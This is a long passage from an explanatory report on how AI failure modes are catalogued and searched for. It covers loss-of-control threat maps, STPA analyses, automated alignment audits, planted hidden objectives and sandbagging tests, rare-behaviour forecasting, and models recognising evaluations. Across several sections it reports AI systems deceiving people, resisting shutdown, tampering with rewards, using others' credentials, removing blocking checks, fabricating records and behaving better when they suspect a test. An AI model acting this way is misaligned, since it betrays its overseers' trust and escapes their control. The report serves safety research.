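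Independent teams are expensive, and an incident record takes years to build up. *Fault seeding* offers another way to measure a search. An organiser secretly plants faults in a system and then sees what share of them the testers find. Suppose that the organiser plants 20 faults in a program. The testers find 15 of these, along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found three-quarters of both:

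30 × 20 / 15 = 40 real faults

So about 10 real faults remain. The formula is the same as for two teams, with the organiser's planted faults replacing the first team's list. The organiser knows how many faults were planted, and no one has to argue about whether two vaguely worded entries match. Testers of AI models apply the same principle when they train faults into a model to see whether others can find them.

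An organiser can do something similar with a threat catalogue. They could give analysts the drawings and control program of a plant that had an accident long ago, without telling them about the accident. Kletz's reactor would work well if none of the analysts had read his newsletter. The organiser could also remove ten entries from a finished catalogue and ask reviewers what is missing. The experiment with the car that would not start suggests that even reasonably careful reviewers might find few of them.

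A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that analysts find nearly all hazards. Analysts who find only 74% of hazards would still find all ten planted ones in about one test in 20. To show with 95% confidence that analysts find at least 95% of hazards, the organiser would need to plant about 59 and the analysts would have to find every one.

The bigger weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The organiser has to think of a fault before planting it, and the failures that matter most here are those that nobody has thought of. Old accidents are better tests because nobody had to imagine them. But famous accidents are already on most checklists, so the organiser should pick obscure ones.

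### Counting hazards without weighing them

All these estimates count every hazard equally, so a spelling mistake on an appointment letter adds as much to the total as a fatal dose. According to the NRC, US nuclear plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Both began with a loss of power from the grid. A search that found only the other 72 would have been 97% complete by count but would have missed almost two-thirds of the risk.

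Splitting entries also distorts the total. If one team lists ten versions of a fire and the other lists "fire" once, whoever compares the lists must decide whether that is one match or ten.

Analysts can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for the severe hazards. Suppose two teams each list five hazards that could kill many people, and three are on both lists. Together they have found seven, and Chapman's formula gives a total of eight, so about one is missing. With such small numbers, the true number missing could easily be zero or three. Analysts also can't tell from the estimate what a missing hazard would do, and it may be worse than the seven already found.

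Good-Turing has the same limit. If a refinery's next incident has a 10% chance of being new, the estimate doesn't show whether it would be another kind of leaking tap or an explosion. If past surprises were mostly minor, that is some reason to expect another minor one, but very large accidents are so rare that 200 incidents might not include any. To test whether analysts would find the worst hazards, an organiser can at least plant severe ones and score them separately. A low score would be a clear reason to search again before anyone relies on the catalogue.

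## How lists of AI failure modes have been compiled

People have compiled lists of AI failure modes in four main ways: collecting dangers from published work, recording incidents, writing risks into rules and, more recently, applying engineers' hazard analysis to AI systems. The method limits what a list can contain. For example, an incident database cannot include a catastrophe before it happens, and a literature review can include one only if somebody has already written about it.

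### Lists compiled from published work

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks taken from other people's lists. Its compilers code each risk by subject and by cause. The cause codes record whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release, so a reader can look up all the accidental harms that AI systems cause after release. The number of entries on a subject is much less informative because it depends on how finely the original authors divided that subject, as with the national lists that the Yucca Mountain team inherited.

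Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) covers a single danger in more depth. The organisation, which tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and extracted 12 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It first compared definitions, but these varied too much to combine. Some covered failures that already happen, while others applied only to very advanced systems. The researchers therefore compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer harm, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun). This gave them three degrees:

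- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The labels help a reader tell a minor fault from a catastrophe, but none of them fits a case in which AI systems take power permanently and leave people alive. That outcome would be too lasting for the second degree and would fall short of the third.

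The 12 scenarios also cover only what people had thought to write down. Even if most of the 130 works described the same scenarios, this would be weak evidence that the list is complete, because authors in a small field read each other's work.

In June 2026 the organisation published a list of a different kind. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces the steps by which a developer could lose control after using an AI system to automate its own research. The main worry is that a system with the wrong goals will help to build its successor and pass those goals on. The map combines existing scenarios, including some from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, with the organisation's own expertise. It applies only to a system that meets three conditions:

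- The developer uses it to automate some or all of its AI research.
- It is capable enough to take the actions on the map, though it may make mistakes or be caught.
- It is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developer intended, and it is inclined to scheme, meaning that it acts covertly in pursuit of them.

Writing down the conditions makes the map safer to reuse, because readers can check whether the conditions hold. But the condition about scheming is hard to check, since a scheming system conceals its intentions. Apollo Research points out that a developer could unknowingly deploy such a system. A developer therefore cannot dismiss the map just because its staff have seen no scheming.

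The map includes only pathways in which the AI system carries out the steps without human involvement. It leaves out malfunctions in systems that aren't scheming, and cases where managers give a system too much access because they underestimate the risk. The 2025 report includes both, so the later map is narrower, though more detailed.

### Lists compiled from incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, many of them news stories, of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems draws on real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. Including demonstrations makes sense because the technology has such a short history.

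Incident lists can contain failures that nobody would have imagined. They are less likely to include failures inside AI companies, which reporters rarely see, and harm that victims cannot trace to an AI system. The worst cases may never reach a database. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them.

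A 2025 California law, SB 53, may soon produce some of the missing reports. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The reports will help people who compile lists of AI failures only if developers notice the incidents and someone outside the government can read the reports.

### Lists written into rules and company policies

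The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. To identify others, signatories must list the risks their model might pose, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic, which roughly means large enough to affect society as a whole.

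Naming risks in advance has the same advantage as Germany's rule on aircraft crashes, because a developer cannot avoid analysing a named risk by arguing that it is unlikely. But people can still interpret a named risk differently. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The EU code's covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If staff could not shut a model down for an hour but knew how they would eventually do it, this would seem to count under the EU definition but not under the other. Two companies could therefore both list "loss of control" and analyse different events, as the teams at the ammonia store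 did with "leak from the feed pipe".

Twelve developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 47%, nearly three times the median.

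Most developers scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyber attacks, and do not define a process for identifying others. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without logging the changes or giving a clear reason, which reviewers of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste project would not have accepted.

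These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may search for unknown risks without saying so, or promise a search and do it badly. Several of the evaluators had also helped write the framework that the scoring criteria come from. Still, the near-zero scores on unknown risks depend less on fine judgement than the overall percentages do, since a reader can check whether a document describes such a search.

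SB 53 may discourage large developers from committing to more in their frameworks, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate those commitments, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The nuclear industry had a similar reason to object when the NRC proposed adding weapons to its design basis threat.

### Following one hazard with STPA

"Loss of control" is too broad for an engineer to design against. Two recent studies used STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, to work out how loss of control could happen.

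Barrett and colleagues studied a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system. They asked how the properties of AI could cause failures in the controller, the means of carrying out commands, the process and the sensors. They produced a table of prompts that analysts can use much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. One prompt is that an AI system may work much faster than the people supervising it.

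In one worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI system to flag online chats that may contain bomb threats. Officers tell it to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The system learns that this would produce more false alarms than the staff could read, so it ignores the instruction. The officers see only that it has disobeyed and force it to comply, which could cause staff to miss a real threat among the false alarms. A list of component failures would probably include the disobedience but not the instruction, which was more dangerous.

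Carlucci and colleagues analysed an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They used a generic company, reconstructed from public documents, and identified six losses and eight hazards. One hazard leads to a loss as follows:

| Stage of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's code or internal systems |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match what the model can do, or how independently it works |
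| Requirement | If they stop matching, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Command | The safety team stops a running copy of the agent |
| Unsafe control action | The team gives the command after the agent has already produced something harmful |
| Loss scenario 1 | The team sees the need to stop the agent, but the approval procedure takes too long |
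| Loss scenario 2 | A warning exists, but it reaches the team late or never |

In a hypothetical case, a warning takes 20 minutes to reach the team, approval takes another 40, and the agent can do serious damage within 15. Even with instant approval, the team would be five minutes late. The company needs a limit on the total delay, and someone who looked only at the approval procedure would not have set one.

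This chain can happen without anyone making a mistake or the model scheming. The June 2026 threat map applies only to scheming systems, so it would not include this chain. A company that used only the map could be prepared for a deceptive model but too slow to stop an honest one that was causing damage by accident.

Carlucci and colleagues used a method for studying how ordinary work drifts and found another route to the same hazard. When the company replaces its model with a more capable one, the agent's behaviour can change overnight, while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old model. They also read developers' published policies as if they were design documents, and found that the policies name someone who can expand a model's use before the full review is complete, but no one with matching power to restrict it. The companies may have such a person, but outsiders cannot check.

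The study produced candidates without ranking them or confirming that any had occurred. For the STPA, one language model proposed the loss scenarios for each unsafe command and a second grouped them, which may have skewed the selection. Barrett and colleagues also say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. They cite an earlier study in which STPA found causes that unstructured analysis could miss, but unstructured analysis is a weak baseline. The two studies share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their similar conclusions are not independent support for the method.

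### Putting probabilities on AI risks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the nuclear analysts' method of combining the failure rates of parts does not work for a modern AI model. Engineers cannot divide the model into such parts, because its abilities are spread through a trained network. Its decision rules also change with each new release or round of training. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

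Their version therefore begins with what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. Analysts trace each of these forward to possible harm to society, and also work backwards from the harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions. Finally, they combine the estimates for all the assessed risks in a report card.

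The bands are more honest than a single number, but they limit what analysts can conclude. Suppose that a pathway needs three things to happen in turn, and that analysts put the probability of each, given the one before, between 0.01 and 0.1. The probability of the whole pathway is then between

0.01³ = 10^−6 and 0.1³ = 10^−3

If the threshold for exclusion is 10^−4, the analysts cannot tell whether the pathway meets it. The true figure is less likely to be at either extreme, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. That could easily happen if the same experts supplied all three.

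Carlucci and colleagues think numerical methods are not ready to be used for assessing loss of control. Nobody has an established way to divide such an event into steps, there has never been a catastrophic case, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are too immature to supply the missing figures. They accept that cyber attacks are different, because ATT&CK already divides them into steps and analysts have years of records.

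In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for numerical risk estimates. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also evaluates developers' frameworks. They argue that analysts can use numbers to compare scenarios, identify which safeguards would reduce risk most, and later check their estimates against incidents. Where data are missing, experts can supply probability ranges, and a computer can combine them in thousands of simulated trials. Touzet and colleagues also warn against trusting figures just because they look precise. For example, a simple model might treat 101 attempts at email fraud as independent, although an attacker who fails 100 times will change the next attempt.

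Simulated trials show what the experts' guesses imply when combined, but they add no evidence about an event that has never happened, so the two positions are closer than they appear. The trials can help identify which guess matters most, but they are a poor reason to rule out a catastrophic pathway. For cyber attacks and fraud, experts can use later incidents to correct their guesses.

### Failures that several safeguards share

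Developers who cannot make any one safeguard reliable often use several, hoping that one will work if another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined when this approach fails by comparing seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and a third adjusts the internal activity that represents concepts such as honesty.

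If each of ten techniques fails with a probability of 0.1, and they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, and the other nine add no protection. Dung and Mai use these two extremes, but a case in between is also worrying. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, and that their other failures are independent. Each technique can still have a total failure probability of 0.1, but the probability that all ten fail is now about 0.05, which is 500 million times the probability under full independence.

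They then checked the techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. One is a sudden jump in capability, which could take a model beyond the level at which a technique works. Another is that a safe system performs much worse than an unsafe one, in which case some developers will build the unsafe one, however good the technique is. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though some share fewer than others.

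This was a theoretical exercise, and nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together. It also left out monitoring and other safeguards that are meant to limit the damage from a badly behaved model and may have different weaknesses. Even so, it gives compilers a reason to record which safeguards a failure would defeat. A catalogue with one row per safeguard could list the same jump in capability seven times, with a note in each row that the other six safeguards would still provide protection. Aircraft engineers use common mode analysis to look for this kind of error.

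### Which listed threats have evidence behind them

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They selected 19 studies and made 25 assessments, because some studies covered more than one property. For each assessment, three authors separately judged whether the study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

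A study that was clearly inadequate on any of the three counted as "speculative". One that mostly needed caution supported a "weak" verdict for or against the property, and only a study that did well on at least two of the three could support a stronger one. The results were:

| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning independently | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
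| Copying itself to other computers | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Pursuing a wrong goal that happened to fit its training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation, including whether it is under test | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
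| Deceiving people to achieve a goal | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". Deception and the wrong-goal entry get the same label, although the evidence for them differs greatly. Six assessments support deception, though in most of the experiments the researchers had instructed the model to pursue a goal that called for deception or had strongly steered it that way. The wrong-goal entry rests on one study, which Uuk and colleagues suspect may show only random or inconsistent behaviour.

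The evidence on resisting shutdown has a similar weakness. The experiments put models in an artificial crisis, and in one set of scenarios a harmful action was the only way for the model to protect its goal, so it may have been solving the puzzle it was given. An experiment on exploiting flaws in scoring, by Denison and colleagues (2024), is more troubling. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models then altered their own reward without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it.

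None of these assessments would justify removing an entry. The two on self-copying disagree partly because one study tested many separate tasks and the other tested fewer but more complete scenarios. In a PIRT exercise, an item this important and poorly understood would go near the top of the list for new experiments.

Situational understanding is the only property with a negative verdict, and that verdict is the one most likely to be out of date. The strongest study in the review found that models failed its tests of this ability, but the review covers only models released up to mid-2025. Developers have reason to expect an ability shown by one model to appear in later ones, but a failure is much weaker evidence about later models, just as Shell's old tests of a catalyst were weak evidence about the new composition. The verdict also depended on how strictly the reviewers scored, and more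 generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". In May 2026 Apollo Research warned that models' awareness of being tested could undermine security assessments.

The review favoured influential studies, which makes the evidence for threats look stronger because striking positive findings attract more attention than null results. Working against this, no study rated well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment, and that may never change for the most dangerous abilities. Researchers cannot responsibly let a model copy itself across the internet as a test, so some threats may have to stay on the list without stronger evidence. The review also left out cases in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, so its verdicts don't apply to that threat.

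### What carries over from engineering

Sceptics and defenders agree that AI developers should write down how things could go wrong, but disagree about how much of the engineers' method still works without four of the conditions it usually relies on.

AI developers lack a stable design to study. The NRC's materials panel could study the same bolts for a year, but an AI developer may replace its model before such a study is finished. An entry such as "nobody has the authority to restrict a model's use" doesn't depend on which model is running, but "the model cannot copy itself" may no longer be true after the next release. Developers could therefore keep the entries about their organisation from one model to the next and recheck every exclusion that depends on what a model cannot do.

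The mechanism is also poorly understood, which is a particular problem for methods that work upward from a system's parts. Touzet and colleagues give an example of FMEA for AI in which the component is the system's "alignment mechanism", the failure mode is deception and the severity is catastrophic. The row identifies a serious danger, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide which part to inspect. The fault-tree box labelled "Software Fails" has the same problem.

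Barrett and colleagues defend STPA by arguing that it already copes with people, who are also hard to inspect and sometimes deceptive. Analysts can use it to study how a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands without knowing what each employee is thinking. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI systems may differ in speed and in how widely they could deceive, and that nobody knows whether the method would work for systems far more capable than people. They argue that if an analysis showed that no arrangement of controls could work, that would be a good reason not to build the system.

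The comparison with people holds for much of the analysis. An analyst doesn't need to know why the model behaved badly to see that a stop command might come too late. But STPA also requires the analyst to work out why a controller would give an unsafe command. For Kletz's chemical reactor, an analyst could have found the reason by reading the program. When an AI model is the controller, nobody wrote the rule it follows, so the analyst has to guess the reason or infer it from experiments.

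When engineers don't know what causes a failure, they can still limit the damage, as Boeing did with the 787's battery. Apollo Research similarly advises AI developers to control where they use a model, what tools they give it and what they permit it to do, because methods for judging a model's abilities are immature. This requires listing the harmful things a model could do with each tool, which is much easier than listing the reasons it might do them.

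Failure data are scarce too. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can learn from accidents as older industries did, because some of the possible harm is irreversible. Touzet and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation became much safer after making risk modelling central to their work. That is a fair reason to try risk modelling for AI, but those industries improved their models with decades of data on accidents and near misses, so their record doesn't show how well the models would have worked without such data. Touzet and colleagues also argue that developers will need AI systems whose safety can be proved before they can match the firm guarantees that other industries give for the worst events.

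Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. If a valve opens in all 300 realistic tests, an engineer can say with about 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. The same calculation for an AI model assumes that it behaves in use as it did in the tests. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, another 3,000 passes may provide no evidence of how it behaves in use. Ruling out a failure mode because the model behaved well in tests therefore requires separate evidence that it behaves the same way outside them. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need "white-box" access for this reason, so that they can examine the model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

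## Searching an AI model for unlisted failures before release

A list compiled from published work, incidents or hazard analysis contains only failures that somebody has already described or worked out. An AI developer can also run a new model before release and see what it does. In *red teaming*, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In open-ended red teaming, they do not decide in advance which failure to look for, so they may find one that nobody has proposed.

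### Automated auditing

A few testers cannot hold enough conversations to cover what millions of users will ask, so developers now have AI models do much of the work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for this. A person writes a short seed instruction, such as "find out whether an accounting assistant hides its mistakes". An *auditor* model turns it into a scenario by writing the assistant's instructions, sending messages as the finance manager and making up the ledgers the assistant requests. A *judge* model then scores each transcript for misbehaviour, and people read the worst ones.

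Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. It has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Somebody has to write the seeds, which limits how open the search is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default seeds cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Seeds work rather like the guide words in a HAZOP, directing the auditor to certain places, so it can miss failures elsewhere.

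Audits have found behaviour that a list of dangers would probably have left out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had an agent hold hundreds of probing conversations with it in parallel. Some long conversations drifted into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. OpenAI also uses auditing agents. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

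These results show that a failure can happen, but not how often. The results depend on the auditors' access and resources (РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, 2026) and can also depend on the background information the auditors receive (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026).

A judge model can also leave gaps in an audit by declining to rate some transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers asked two models to rate 893 Petri transcripts, and one of them, Claude Opus 5, declined to rate 126. Most of these concerned cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ratings were of the auditor's behaviour, but an ordinary audit would have the same gap if its judge declined to rate transcripts on such dangerous subjects.

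Developers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.

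### Planting a fault for the auditors to find

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors would have found a fault had there been one. Researchers measure auditors' ability to find faults by fault seeding, which for an AI model means deliberately training a fault into it.

In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people examined a model that its makers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the teams found it. A team can do this exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested them on the same model. A single agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this exercise while developing the agents,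 so the figures may overstate the agents' ability. A second agent, built for broad searches, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of one model, using four combinations of training methods, which gave 56 models. One behaviour was a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right:

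| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Two of the tools made the agent perform worse. With the Petri summaries, it asked fewer questions of its own and instead followed up the possible problems they flagged. The honesty tool made models report faults they did not have. Other tools helped the agent find particular behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting with it. But when a tool made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour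 from that.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. Suppose, with an invented figure, that there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault. If auditors find 58% of such faults and raise no false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

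If they find only 22%, the chance falls to about 8%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true rate for accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may be easier to find because the training that creates them leaves clear traces inside the model.

Their agent also knew that every model had something to find, which real auditors do not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging, or concealing how capable they were. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one that was sandbagging and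 wrongly judged that all three innocent models were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five innocent.

The people who built the sandbagging models were trying to fool the auditors, so an accidental fault might be easier to find. The exercise had too few models and only one team of auditors, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate, but it does show that a false alarm can be as much of a problem as a miss.

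Specialised detectors do not solve the problem of finding unlisted failures. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews methods for finding sandbagging, hidden triggers and cheating, and concludes that each detector needs the target behaviour to be specified in advance. Most also need labelled examples of that behaviour.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

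Once a failure is in the catalogue, developers need to know how often it will happen. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, testers who try a thousand will almost certainly miss the failure, but a billion requests would produce about a thousand cases.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by measuring how likely it is to produce a harmful answer. A model's answers vary, so the same request may produce 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Most requests have a tiny probability of producing a harmful answer, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The largest probability in the sample tends to rise as testers try more requests. Jones and colleagues found that this increase is regular. If p is the largest probability expected among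 n requests, −ln p shrinks by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

In this invented example, testers measure the first two rows and forecast the others:

| Requests | −ln p | Largest probability, p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |

Each value of −ln p is three-quarters of the one above it. The testers should therefore expect one request in 100,000 to succeed about once in 50 attempts, although none of the requests they tried succeeded nearly that often.

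Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten largest probabilities in the sample. They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the largest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be good enough for ranking entries.

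The method assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when requests change, for example because attackers learn which ones work. Somebody also has to name a behaviour before the method can estimate its probability, so the method cannot add new entries to a catalogue.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for such estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtained reliable estimates from a tenth of the usual number of samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, direct more of their sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that such methods can return an estimate of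 zero for the rarest failures, which is as misleading as an empty accident record.

Williams and colleagues instead counted misbehaviour in their replayed conversations and used the rate as a forecast. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. On average, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

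### Predicting misalignment from the training data

Training a model on data with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave in many other ways. For example, a model trained to flatter people about their business plans might also become deceptive. Developers usually discover this wider misbehaviour by auditing the finished model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict it from the data before training.

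Researchers set more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure mode significantly more common. Leading AI models did little better than chance when asked directly. On questions split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time.

A system that divided the task into parts did better. One AI model read the dataset and reported its harmful patterns, and a second step scored how strongly and how broadly those patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these scores with how often the failure mode had appeared after other training runs and how often the model already showed it. The system's predictions were right 69.7% of the time on models and datasets it had not seen. Given one case in which the failure mode increased and one in which it did not,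 the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time.

The system is too inaccurate to decide what goes into a catalogue. In the original test set, the failure mode increased in about 22% of cases. If the system is right 70% of the time, both when the failure mode increases and when it doesn't, then in 1,000 cases it would catch 154 of the 220 increases and miss 66. It would also raise 234 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The warnings could still help a developer decide which datasets to examine first.

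The tests used multiple-choice questions and small datasets of about 1,000 examples, so the result may not hold for a full training run. The system also forecasts only listed failure modes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score for a broad push towards misbehaviour might help detect unlisted ones, but they have not tested this.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers run a million independent trials and see no failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1,000,000. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

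(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,000,000

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At three failures in a million, a billion uses would produce 3,000 failures. There may be none, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. That might be acceptable if the failures were rude answers, but even one could be too many if it gave working instructions for making a biological weapon. The testers would need three billion clean trials to lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses.

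Even this limit depends on favourable assumptions. If the million trials consist of 1,000 scenarios, each reworded slightly 1,000 times, and a failure depends mainly on the scenario, there are only about 1,000 independent trials. The limit is then 3 in 1,000, or three million cases in a billion uses. If the judge model misses half the failures, the limit doubles. The limit also holds only if the trials resemble real use, including uses that appear only after release.

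### When the model recognises the test

The calculation also fails if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but also 5.38% of real conversations. Models may recognise tests less often while working than when asked. In a November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers, described by Infobae, six models were run without being asked about testing. They mentioned that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of trials, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in comparable real use.

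If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 10,000 of the million failure-free trials show how it behaves in use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

It is less clear whether models behave better when they recognise a test. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts. When the experimenter added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

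*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the trials in which its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This does not prove that suspicion made it safer, because the model may have suspected a test mostly when the danger was obvious, and obvious dangers are easier to avoid.

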